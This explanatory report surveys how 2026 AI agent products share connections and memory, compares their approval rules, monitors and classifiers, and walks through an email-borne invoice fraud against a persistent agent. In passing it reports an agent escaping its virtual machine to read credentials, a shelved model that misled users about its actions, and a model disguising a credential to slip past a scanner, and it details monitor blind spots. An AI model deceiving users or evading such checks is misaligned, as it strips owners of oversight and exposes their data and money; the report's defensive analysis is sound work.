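In early 2025 OpenAI had two separate agents. Operator could click and type on websites, and deep research could analyse many sources and write a report. OpenAI noticed that many requests people gave Operator were better suited to deep research, so in July 2025 it combined the two in ChatGPT agent. Users had to log in to a connected site through the new agent's browser before it could act there. OpenAI later closed Operator's website and has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now refers users to a successor, ChatGPT Work.

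Coding agents began as separate products. Anthropic had Claude Code for developers and added Cowork, its agent for office tasks, at the start of 2026. OpenAI had Codex, and in April 2026 it began to use Codex for other jobs. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes agents shared by a team. They run on Codex in the cloud and can start on a schedule or pick up requests in Slack. One that OpenAI uses itself collects figures every Friday, draws charts and sends a report to the team, whose members needn't know that a coding agent produced it.

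ChatGPT Work followed on 9 July 2026. It makes documents, spreadsheets and websites from a user's files and connected apps. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it has Codex technology built in. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) compares it with Cowork, since both can use a person's computer in the background. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Atlas, its separate web browser, and moved browsing into ChatGPT and Codex.

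The always-on products arrived in the autumn, although Google's Gemini Spark was already working across Gmail, Docs and Sheets from Google's servers. Google also announced that Gems, customised versions of Gemini that a user opens for one kind of task, would become Skills from November. Gemini selects and applies skills based on their relevance, so the user no longer has to pick one. Meta introduced Muse shortly before OpenAI launched Dots. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Dots launched on 29 September, at first only on the Pro and Business Premium plans, with a beta for large organisations.

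Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. Duet sends a morning summary and, according to Business Today, checks the user's connected accounts every few hours, so it can miss something that happens between checks. OpenAI began a small test of its Dots personal agents on the $20 Plus plan on 19 November, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026), and opened them to all Plus subscribers on 2 December.

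Product names are a poor guide to how the underlying systems are merging, because the number of products has not clearly fallen. OpenAI retired Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas but added Work, workspace agents and Dots. It also sells OpenAI Presence, a managed service for companies that it keeps separate from workspace agents. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Tag, an agent that joins Slack channels as a team member and, according to Quartz (2026), builds a memory from the conversations there.

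### One agent under several names

OpenAI has gone furthest in reusing one agent across its products. Codex runs the workspace agents and supplies technology for Work, and a dot can pass jobs to Codex or Work. Samir Ahmed, who leads work on Dots at OpenAI, told Engadget that Work and Codex threads started by a dot count toward the subscriber's usual limits (*OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Dots began on GPT-6 Astra and can now also use GPT-6.1 Terra. Subscribers can choose both models in Codex.

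Chat is still partly separate from Work and Codex. When OpenAI put new models into Work and Codex in September, it noted that Chat used different ones. Two weeks later it changed the Chat models but not those in Work and Codex. But Chat has been gaining agent features. Since mid-October, the strongest setting in the chat tab has been able to divide a task among several agents and show what each one did.

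A dot that hands a programming job to Codex is more like a coordinator with specialist workers than a single program. This matters for safety because the dot and Codex may have different rules about when to ask for approval. Engadget does not report which rules apply to the thread the dot starts.

The evidence that these tools are becoming one is weaker at Anthropic. Duet runs on Claude Opus 5.5, but sharing a model with Claude Code is little proof that the two are one agent, since any outside company can build its own agent on the same model. They would be one agent only if they also shared a harness, and it is unclear from Anthropic's launch notes whether they do.

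### Connections that work everywhere

The strongest evidence for convergence is that the tools share connectors. Search Engine Journal reported, citing OpenAI's privacy and safety page, that Dots, ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex share plugin permissions. A dot uses the connections its owner has already set up. When OpenAI let some subscribers text their dots in October, those conversations used the same plugins.

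The products also share a catalogue for these connections. In July OpenAI replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory, which its developer guidelines call a "universal directory shared by ChatGPT and Codex". A plugin can combine connected apps with skills. OpenAI's *Plugins in Codex* explains that installing a plugin doesn't by itself give access to any new data, because the user still needs access to the underlying app. For large organisations, OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* says that products added later will inherit the same administrative and security controls once their enterprise versions are generally available.

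Anthropic's Duet uses the app connections and skills from a user's existing Claude account. A subscriber who connected Gmail to ask Claude about old messages doesn't have to reconnect it for Duet to watch the mailbox. So at both companies, connections that users made for an on-demand assistant now serve a persistent agent.

The rules for using a connection vary more between products than the connections themselves do. Claude Code has its own permission modes, including the automatic checks that Anthropic made the default in August. Codex Cloud, which runs coding tasks on OpenAI's servers, has separate settings that companies use to control access. In Dots, enterprise administrators can separately switch off the cloud browser, network access and use of the cloud computer.

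Background runs are also treated differently from live chats. A dot that researches without a request may read connected sources and take private notes, but its research tools can't send messages or change anything through a plugin. Scheduled checks follow other rules. At xAI, an approval request from a live chat waits for the user, while one from a routine or another background trigger expires after about ten minutes. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that tasks started by an outside event are off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. These differences are evidence against a full merger of chat and background tools, though users have good reason to want them.

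### Memory, except in coding

In August 2026, Anthropic merged the memories of Claude's chat assistant and Cowork. Cowork can now draft an update for a user's manager from what the user has said in chat, and chat can use what Cowork learns. Claude also now saves topics during a conversation instead of writing a summary at the end, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. Users can read the saved topics as a list of files, and a correction to one applies everywhere afterwards. Memory is on by default for individuals but off by default for Team and Enterprise organisations (Anthropic, 2026).

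Claude Code was not part of the change. Similarly, when OpenAI improved ChatGPT's memory for business customers in June, the update did not affect Codex memory, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). Neither company gave a reason. One possible reason is that a coding agent needs facts about a project, which often belong in the project's files where colleagues can see them, while a personal assistant mostly needs facts about one person. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* describes the earlier separation of Claude's memories as partly deliberate.

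The newest agents use memories from older products, but the memories aren't fully merged. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that Dots use context from earlier ChatGPT and Codex conversations. But a dot also keeps its own memories, and deleting the dot doesn't delete ChatGPT's. Correcting a mistake in ChatGPT therefore may not correct it in the dot. Duet starts with the memory from the user's Claude account, but it isn't clear whether later corrections in one carry over to the other.

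### One app or several

In July, OpenAI merged its Codex desktop app into a new ChatGPT desktop app that holds Chat, Work and Codex. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* presents the app as the clearest expression of OpenAI's strategy. A week later, OpenAI put Chat and Work conversations into one list but kept Codex in a separate view with its own history. Users still have to choose which to use, and OpenAI's help index, *ChatGPT*, directs them to switch to Codex for software development.

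Dots have their own tab in the mobile app that OpenAI redesigned for December. Anthropic released a standalone app for Duet, a similar agent, even though it has been merging its desktop apps. Of the four tests, the interface is the least informative about safety, because a separate app can use the same tokens as the old one.

Access also varies by subscription and country. Duet admits only Pro and Max subscribers in the United States, from a waitlist, and excludes Team and Enterprise customers. Texting a dot requires a Pro plan. ChatGPT agent was initially unavailable in the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland, and Dots was initially unavailable there and in the UK. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) attributes the Dots delay to the time that regulatory approvals took. The delay lasted only about two months, so it is weak evidence of where the products are heading, but European subscribers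 had a less unified product at the same price during that time.

### The products compared

In the table, "not documented" marks a point that the companies' notes and the press reports leave open.

| Product | One agent | One set of connections | One memory | One interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work | Contains Codex technology | Shared with Chat, Codex and Dots | Not documented | Same app and conversation list as Chat |
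| Codex | Also does jobs for Dots and runs workspace agents | Shared with Chat, Work and Dots | Separate from ChatGPT's in June 2026 | Same desktop app, separate view |
| Workspace agents | Run on Codex | Not documented | Own memory | ChatGPT and Slack |
| Dots | Pass some jobs to Work or Codex | Shared with Chat, Work and Codex | Own memory, which draws on ChatGPT and Codex | Own tab in ChatGPT, and text messages |
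| Claude Cowork | Not documented | Not documented | Shared with Claude chat | Desktop, phone and Claude's Chrome extension |
| Claude Code | Not documented | Not documented | Separate in August 2026 | Not documented |
| Claude Duet | Not documented | Takes over those in the Claude account | Takes over Claude's; later exchange not documented | Separate app |
| Gemini Spark | Not documented | Works across Google services; shared permissions not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
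| Muse | Not documented | User chooses the apps; sharing not documented | Remembers earlier interactions; sharing not documented | Separate app |

OpenAI's products share connections and come close to sharing one agent. Anthropic has combined some of its products' memories and lets Duet inherit connections, but Claude Code remains separate in the one respect Anthropic has clarified. Google and Meta have general-purpose agents, but the record contains hardly anything about how these relate to the companies' coding tools. The claim that everything is becoming one tool is therefore too strong. Chat and background work are merging faster than either is merging with coding, and connections are merging faster than memory.

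### When an old permission reaches a new agent

Suppose the joinery owner connected her mailbox to ChatGPT in May 2026 to ask about old orders. She read each answer at her desk. When OpenAI changed to the Plugin Directory in July, it left existing connections in place. If she creates a dot in December, it can use the same connection, which she approved four months before OpenAI announced Dots.

Her mail service doesn't need to ask for her permission again, because the token still permits the same operations. In May, a stranger's email reached the model only if she asked a question that brought it up. In December, the agent may read the email overnight, before she knows it exists, and the stranger could then influence the agent without her having asked it anything.

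The change can happen without the user doing anything that looks like granting new access. Ortiz, a reporter who had been sceptical of agents, describes opening the Dots tab on her phone and setting up a dot almost by chance. Without further input from her, it began sending notifications about things it had noticed, and they impressed her. She doesn't list the apps it had read. Her experience shows why companies carry connections over, because an agent that already has access is useful on its first day without having to ask for each service first.

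Sharing also combines permissions that were safer apart. The owner may have connected her mail for one purpose and her files for another, and never used both in the same chat. A single persistent agent can use both in one run. If it can also send data out, it meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, even though the owner never decided to combine those permissions.

Existing permissions don't always cover new actions. In June, when ChatGPT gained the ability to act in Slack as well as search it, some of the new actions needed wider OAuth scopes, and OpenAI warned that users might have to reconnect Slack or ask an administrator. A new agent is therefore still limited by the scopes of the existing token, but if the owner granted broad access for convenience in a chat, the agent inherits all of it.

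Approvals can similarly remain in effect after circumstances change. In a December post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), OpenAI wrote that a dot is now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given". This should reduce fatigue from repeated requests, but people give permission for a particular task, and Salerno and colleagues had warned against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

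Shared memory adds a second path from chat to action. If Claude saves a false account number from a document the owner discussed in chat, Cowork may later use it in a payment file. The Next Web notes that Cowork can act on a person's computer and now also has months of context about that person. It cites researchers' July finding that Cowork could read credentials on a Mac after escaping its virtual machine. Since the August merger, an intruder who got that far might also find the owner's personal history.

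### What a single control point is worth

Keeping the tools separate would also have drawbacks. The owner would have to connect her mailbox three times, and if she later stopped trusting the mail connector, she would have to remove it in three places. People forget tools they no longer use, and a forgotten tool may still hold a refresh token. With one list, she can see every connected service and cut off a compromised one everywhere at once, though this doesn't erase what the dot has already saved.

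Companies gain more from this than individuals because they have more accounts to manage. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced an Admin plugin that lets an administrator review people's effective permissions and manage access across Work and Codex. Effective permissions are those left after all the settings have been applied, and they are hard to work out by hand. Records have also improved in places. With ChatGPT agent, a company's compliance logs showed the conversation but not the agent's individual actions. OpenAI lets companies monitor workspace agents through the same logging interface and suspend them if something goes wrong.

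A vendor can also repair a shared connector once, whereas many of OpenClaw's separately built chat adapters needed the same repair. But a flaw in a shared connector exposes every product that relies on it.

"One control point" also overstates how unified the controls are at present. OpenAI lists six kinds of setting that affect an app in a company workspace: whether the plugin is available, whether the workspace allows the app, which roles may use it, which outside account the user has connected, which actions are possible, and when ChatGPT has to ask first. Even if these settings are in one place, someone still has to understand how they combine. For example, an administrator who blocks an app's actions may leave available the information that ChatGPT has already copied from it by syncing.

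OpenAI left Dots, its persistent agents, off by default for Enterprise customers in September. Ortiz reports that OpenAI will turn them on by default when a free trial ends on 13 January 2027, although dpa-AFX describes enterprise access as already on. In the summer, employees could use a mail plugin only in chats and tasks they had set up themselves. An administrator who approved one then should decide before the January date whether the approval also covers a persistent agent.

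### A shared list with separate permissions

A vendor can give users the benefit of keeping all their connections in one list without the danger of letting one approval cover every way of running an agent. For each connected service, the list could show which tools may use it and whether they may do so in the background. Background use could be off by default for any connection set up before the agent.

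OpenAI has built part of this. Dots share connections with the other products, but a dot acting without a request can only read and take notes, and neither the owner's custom rules nor the dot can lift that limit. The limit protects the owner against unrequested messages and changes, but it doesn't let her keep a connection for chat while denying it to unrequested research. The dot can also still read a false fact and save it in its notes.

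A separate switch would make the agent less impressive on its first day, and it would add a question per service to the setup, which some people would answer without reading. But the question would come while the owner is awake and thinking about what the agent should do. She may well say yes for her mailbox, but would probably say no for the accountant's file store that she connected in April and hasn't opened since.

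## September to December 2026: the permission rules of the new always-on agents

The joinery owner's connections determine which accounts an agent can reach, but the agent's vendor decides what it may do there without asking her. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later, and Anthropic launched Claude Duet in October.

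Each company relies mainly on a different kind of limit. When a dot is working without a request, OpenAI withholds the tools it would need to act. Anthropic requires approval for a list of actions and prohibits Duet from ever taking a few others. Meta puts a monitor between Muse and the internet. Nearly all the descriptions of these safeguards come from the companies, often repeated by reporters. They cover how the products are supposed to behave, but not how reliably they do.

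### Dots: reading without a request

OpenAI limits a dot's unprompted work, which it calls proactive research, to reading permitted sources and saving private notes. It also bars the dot from controlling a browser or computer during this work, according to the OpenAI help page quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*.

The limit applies to the tools, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. A stranger's email might lead the model to try to forward the owner's invoices, but the model has no tool for doing so during proactive research.

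The help page says only that the research tools can't send messages or make changes "directly". The dot can still act later on what it found, under its ordinary rules. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* repeats an example from OpenAI in which a dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved. If a dot notes something false, its later action will be based on that error.

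Scheduled checks follow different rules from proactive research. When the owner tells a dot to review her calendar every morning, she has given it a task, even if she is asleep when it runs. So she can't assume that everything a dot does at night is read-only.

### Built-in rules, custom rules and a separate check

For ordinary work, a dot starts with built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that changing a password or permanently deleting data requires the user's explicit consent. Purchases need approval too. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* reports that purchases through ChatGPT Wallet also require biometric verification, such as a fingerprint. A dot can also make approved purchases with a card the user has saved on a shop's website.

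Users can then write custom rules that make the dot more or less independent. Tom's Guide suggests letting the dot draft emails but requiring approval of the exact wording and recipients before it sends one. It also suggests telling the dot that a budget is a spending limit and doesn't authorise a purchase.

It isn't clear how much of a custom rule is enforced by software and how much the model has to interpret. Tom's Guide warns that a privacy instruction doesn't restrict the dot's access. If the owner never wants a dot to read her accountant's files, disconnecting the file store is safer than writing a rule against reading them.

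OpenAI's safety page, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), also lists a separate check before a dot acts. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* says the safeguards can pause or stop a dot's work if they detect malicious instructions or behaviour. Neither source says whether the check can read the emails that prompted an action or, like Claude Code's classifier, only the owner's request and the action itself.

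A check outside the agent is useful even without an attacker, because the owner otherwise relies on the agent's own reports. Business Standard reported that, the day before launching Dots, OpenAI shelved a more powerful model that had been very willing to mislead users about its actions. Dots launched on a different model, GPT-6 Astra, so the finding doesn't directly apply to them.

Owners can open a dot's cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing, and can pause the dot from its profile. Tom's Guide notes that pausing may not stop scheduled tasks or jobs the dot has handed to Codex or ChatGPT Work, which may need to be stopped one by one. An owner who sees a dot making a mistake may therefore have to look in several places to stop it.

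Companies have less time to decide about dots than Ortiz's January date suggests. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces get dots by default from 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opts out.

### Duet: an approval card outside the model

Duet sorts actions into three groups: those it must never take, those it must ask the user about, and those an automated check decides on.

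When Duet needs permission to act, the user sees an approval card. *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the card shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including any recipients. The card is outside the model, so nothing Duet reads can approve or reject the action.

If approval were another message in the conversation, someone could send an email falsely claiming that the owner had already agreed, and the agent might act on it. An approval card makes the action wait for the owner's answer, however convincing the email is. But the agent still supplies the details on the card. If it has accepted a false account number, the card will show that number and the owner may approve it.

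Anthropic has described the rule for messages in two ways. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) reports that, at launch, Anthropic said Duet was designed to ask before sending a message, making a payment, signing a document or deleting anything. Pogorelec's later account mentions approval for "potentially sensitive messages", which suggests that Duet may send some routine ones without asking. A user who wants to see every message before it is sent can test this with a harmless one.

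The user must approve each payment and each new account. The same rules apply to background routines, so a payment that comes up at night has to wait for the user. Anthropic admits it is still adjusting how often Duet asks, because "too many requests teach people to tap through them".

### The check of intent and the barred actions

An automated check judges whether each action matches what the user wanted. It runs outside the model doing the task to protect the check from instructions hidden in web pages. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that actions on neither the approval list nor the prohibited list go through the auto mode classifier, which Anthropic also uses in Claude Code.

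If the classifier works as it does in Claude Code, it doesn't receive file contents or connector results, so it can't detect that an account number came from last night's email. It could still detect that deleting a folder is unrelated to a request to schedule a meeting.

Accessing someone else's account, trading securities and moving money between bank accounts remain prohibited even if the user approves them. A prohibition still works when the user is tired or has been deceived, but it also blocks legitimate requests. An owner who wants to move money from her firm's savings account to pay wages has to do it herself.

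Duet can make purchases through Stripe's Link wallet and Shopify's Shop Pay, but the user must approve each one. IBTimes Australia reports that Duet uses a virtual card, so the shop doesn't receive the user's real card details. This limits what a thief could do with a stolen number, but it doesn't help if the user approves a payment to a dishonest shop.

### The filter on outgoing data

Anthropic added another classifier to look for sensitive information in outgoing messages and browser uploads. Under its rules, Duet must never share login credentials, full payment card or bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, even if the user asks. It may share other private information, such as health or financial details, with explicit consent, and an instruction to send the information can count as consent.

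The stricter level could be awkward for a small business, because invoices often include the number of the bank account customers should pay into. Taken literally, the rule would stop Duet from emailing such an invoice for the joinery firm, even though the owner wants her customers to have the number.

When the filter blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for the user's approval. This is more convenient than abandoning the message, but it gives the agent another attempt at sending it. OpenAI's research model had responded to a similar block by disguising a credential to get it past a scanner. The user can catch such a change when reviewing the new version, but only if she recognises the disguised information. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter may miss sensitive information or stop harmless messages during the preview.

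Duet's users can also see less of the agent's work than users of Dots can. They can follow a task list and give instructions while Duet works. But in the preview they can't watch its browser or take control of it, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's Claude Duet AI agent manages work across thousands of connected apps*. Only the user can mark a task as complete.

### Muse: a private machine and a guarded exit

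Meta gives each Muse user a dedicated virtual machine, Muse Secure VM, which holds both the agent and the user's data (Meta, 2026). Meta claims that no one else's agent can reach the machine (quoted in Gear Live, 2026). This separation protects users from one another, but it doesn't stop a user's own agent from sending her data to the wrong person.

Meta built a second agent, called Sentinel, to run alongside its agent Muse. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine but, in Meta's words, is "kept apart from Muse at the system level". Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Changing a calendar or deleting an email in an outside service requires an internet request, so by Meta's description Sentinel should see those actions too.

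According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises anything that is about to leave the machine. A malicious email cannot easily influence a fixed policy. But if the user creates too broad a policy, Sentinel will approve messages she would have refused.

The user chooses which apps to connect, and Muse can ask for permission to act once or always. These choices may matter more to an ordinary user than the virtual machine does, because they determine what the agent is allowed to do without asking again.

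### Passwords and tokens

All three companies say they keep credentials from the model. A dot can sign in to a website with a saved password that the model never sees. With Duet, the user types the password into a form in the Claude app. The form encrypts the password and sends it straight to the cloud browser, which enters it on the website. Anthropic also plans to support the password manager 1Password, so users can approve a sign-in without passing the details through the model.

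When Duet uses a connected app, a separate service adds the sign-in token to each outgoing request, much as a proxy does for GitHub in the online version of Claude Code. Mathrubhumi describes a similar arrangement in Muse, which uses surrogate tokens in place of real credentials and keeps passwords and payment details in encrypted vaults.

These designs prevent the agent from revealing a credential, but the agent can still use the account. An attacker who controls the model doesn't need the mailbox password if the token service will fetch any message the model requests. Scopes and approval rules have to limit those requests.

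Attackers can also imitate a password form. Anthropic warns that a fake form could ask for a Duet user's password, and says that real ones appear only during a sign-in the user has started. Users should therefore refuse a password request that appears at any other time.

### The rules side by side

"Unclear" marks points that the published descriptions cited above leave open.

| Action | Dots | Duet | Muse |
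|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Allowed in permitted apps, including without a request | Allowed in connected apps, with checks every few hours | Allowed in apps the user connects |
| Drafting | Allowed during assigned work; unprompted research may only save private notes | Allowed, for the user to review | Allowed; separate rule unclear |
| Sending | Depends on built-in and custom rules | Approval, at least for potentially sensitive messages, and a filter for private data | Sentinel must approve; the user can allow once or always |
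| Paying | Approval for purchases, plus a biometric check in ChatGPT Wallet | Approval every time; transfers between bank accounts prohibited | Payment details kept in a vault; approval rule unclear |
| Deleting | Explicit consent for permanent deletion | Approval | Unclear |
| Changing credentials | Explicit consent to change a password | Approval to create an account; password changes unclear | Unclear |
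| Background runs | Unprompted research is read-only; scheduled tasks follow other rules | Same approval rules as other work | Sentinel checks outgoing requests; other differences unclear |

OpenAI's rules for unprompted research are the strictest in the table because they allow no outside changes. Anthropic's rules are stricter on payments, since no earlier approval carries over and the user can't authorise a bank transfer at all. Muse is harder to rank because the strength of its monitor depends on policies that a user may have approved with a single tap.

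### Memory after an app is disconnected

When the owner disconnects her mailbox, a dot can no longer fetch messages through that connection, but it keeps what it has already saved. Duet does the same. Someone who disconnects an app because it contained confidential or false information therefore has to deal with the agent's memory separately.

At launch, users couldn't view or edit a dot's individual memories. They could reset the dot, which deleted its conversations, saved memories and scheduled tasks together. Tom's Guide, writing when Dots reached Plus subscribers in December, found that users still couldn't delete individual memories, but didn't say whether users could now view them.

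An all-or-nothing reset discourages people from correcting small mistakes. By December, a dot might have saved how its owner addresses each customer and which supplier always delivers late. To remove one false account number, she would have to delete all of that and set up her schedules again. She also couldn't check beforehand whether the dot had saved the number, unless it told her.

Duet keeps its conversation history until the user deletes it and its memory until the user resets it. Deleting the account removes everything. It is unclear whether users can also correct single topics that Duet has added to its memory, as they can in the memory that Claude's chat assistant shares with Cowork.

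Meta keeps each Muse user's data in that user's own virtual machine. This determines who else can reach the data, but not whether the user can find and remove an individual false memory.

### Complaints and failures since launch

The best-known complaint about Muse came from Matt Robb, who makes technology videos on YouTube. He had asked Muse to help him sell some things on Facebook Marketplace. In widely shared posts, he said it had given someone his home address without permission, for a sale he had never agreed to.

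Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Robb corrected his account after the Meta executive David Singleton got involved. Robb explained that Muse had written a message template containing the pickup address. He had expected it to check with him before sharing the address, but he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". Muse then sent the message to everyone who made him an offer.

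So the agent did have permission, and the original story that it broke its rules was wrong. Robb's mistake still points to a weakness in the design. One tap authorised messages to people who hadn't yet contacted him, and he hadn't realised that it covered his address. A clearer prompt would have named the address and said that future buyers would receive it. Muse could also have let him approve the listing permanently but asked him before giving each buyer the address.

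Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse's Mac app let the agent read all his text messages, although he believed he had explicitly denied access. The app had copied the messages from his computer. Singleton replied that users have to opt in to message syncing. Aten was certain he hadn't, but argued that even if he had clicked something by accident, a product shouldn't surprise people in this way.

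Aten and Singleton disagree about what happened, and a record of each permission would help settle it. The record could show when the user granted access, the exact wording on the screen and the data the permission covered. Users could also use it to find permissions they no longer remember giving.

Mathrubhumi reports that tests before Muse's launch found prompt injections that occasionally got past its guardrails. "Occasionally" is too vague to compare with the measured error rates of other systems. The Indian Express reports that a large online retailer blocked Muse from its shopping site soon after the launch, citing privacy and security risks. The retailer may also have had commercial reasons, so the block is weak evidence that Muse is unsafe.

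Early users of Dots apparently had to answer the same permission questions repeatedly, since OpenAI said in December that a dot had become less likely to ask for permission users had already given. The statement does not indicate how many users this affected. Now that dots repeat fewer questions, their users risk Robb's problem, in which an old permission covers a new recipient. OpenAI could reduce that risk by having dots ask again whenever the recipient, the amount or the type of private data changes.

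Duet has been available to fewer people, and only in the United States. The Standard's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that Anthropic admits Duet can misjudge what is urgent. Because Duet decides when to contact its owner, these mistakes can affect safety as well as convenience. If Duet treats a supplier's change of bank as routine, the owner may not hear about it before the payment is due.

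### The supplier's email under the Dots rules

Suppose the owner has given a dot access to the joinery firm's three connectors, and the fraudster's email arrives at 2:10 with a new account number for the timber supplier.

If the dot finds the email during proactive research, it can read the email and save a note, but it can't edit the supplier list or prepare a payment. If the owner has given the dot the standing task of filing invoices as they arrive, this read-only limit doesn't protect her, because it doesn't apply to assigned work.

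OpenAI's safeguards may pause the dot if an email contains hidden instructions, but they have much less to detect if the email politely states a false account number. In tests by Torres and colleagues, a different filter missed nearly all such emails, so the owner shouldn't rely on detection alone.

During an assigned task, the dot may try to replace the old account number in the supplier list. None of the reported consent rules clearly covers this change, because it isn't a purchase, a password change or a permanent deletion. OpenAI's built-in rules may cover it in some other way. The owner can add a custom rule that requires her approval for any change to a supplier's bank details. Read-only access to the list would be safer, if her file service offers it.

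The morning payment run is scheduled for six. Even if the list is unchanged, the dot may remember the new number from the night's research, and no published source establishes which number it would use. The separate check should examine the action before the dot takes it. To detect the fraud, the check would need information showing that the number had changed or that it came from an email. It is unclear from the accounts of Dots whether the check gets that information.

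**Asking the owner.** OpenAI requires approval for purchases, but it is unclear whether that rule covers preparing a bank payment for later release. In 2025, OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers, but it is also unclear whether a dot would refuse them. If it doesn't refuse, the false payment will be on the owner's phone at breakfast, ready to be released.

### The same email under the Duet rules

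Duet checks connected accounts every few hours, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, so it may not see the email until well after 2:10. If it doesn't check between then and six, it will prepare the payment with the old number, and the fraud will fail only by chance. If it does see the email in time, it may save the new number in its memory or the supplier list.

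**Changing the supplier list.** Anthropic doesn't include editing a list among the actions for which Duet always asks permission. The automated check would probably decide whether to allow the edit, which would seem to match the owner's wishes because she asked the agent to keep the list up to date. If the check can't read the email, it has no basis for flagging the new number.

Anthropic prohibits Duet from moving money between bank accounts. This rule could stop Duet from paying the timber supplier by bank transfer even with the owner's approval, or it might apply only to transfers between her own accounts. It is also unclear whether the rule applies when Duet fills in a payment and a person releases it. IBTimes Australia reports that Duet can prepare payroll for review, which suggests some preparation is allowed.

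If Anthropic treats the transfer as a payment that Duet may make, Duet has to ask the owner every time, and the request has to wait until the owner is awake. The approval card should show where the money is going. Pogorelec doesn't mention a warning that the destination is new or an explanation of where Duet found it. If the card has neither, the false payment would look like any other.

Duet might offer to email the supplier and ask whether the new number is right. The outgoing filter should remove the full number from the message, but the email would still be useless as a check because the fraudster controls the supplier's mailbox and would confirm the change.

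### How the owner can stop the payment

The false number could get past the known safeguards of either product, because it looks like ordinary business information and the owner did ask the agent to pay the invoice. The owner therefore needs a rule for changes to bank details that doesn't depend on the agent recognising a fraud.

She can keep the approved account numbers at her bank, in a list of payees that only she can change. The bank connector would let the agent prepare payments only to payees on this list. When the six o'clock run uses the number from the email, the connector blocks that payment. It should do so even if the agent has already changed its own supplier list. The other payments due that day can go ahead.

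At breakfast, the owner sees that one payment is missing because the account number isn't approved. She calls the supplier at the number in last year's contract, since the number in the email could belong to the fraudster. The supplier says it hasn't changed banks, so she pays the invoice to the old account and warns the supplier that someone is using its mailbox. If the supplier had changed banks, she would add the new account herself, which would take a few minutes and rarely be necessary.

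She still has to remove the false number from the agent's records. She can correct the supplier list by hand. With Duet, she can delete the history or reset the memory. With a dot, she may have to reset everything and set up the morning payments again. If she decides this is too much trouble, the false number may stay in the dot's memory, but the connector will keep rejecting it.
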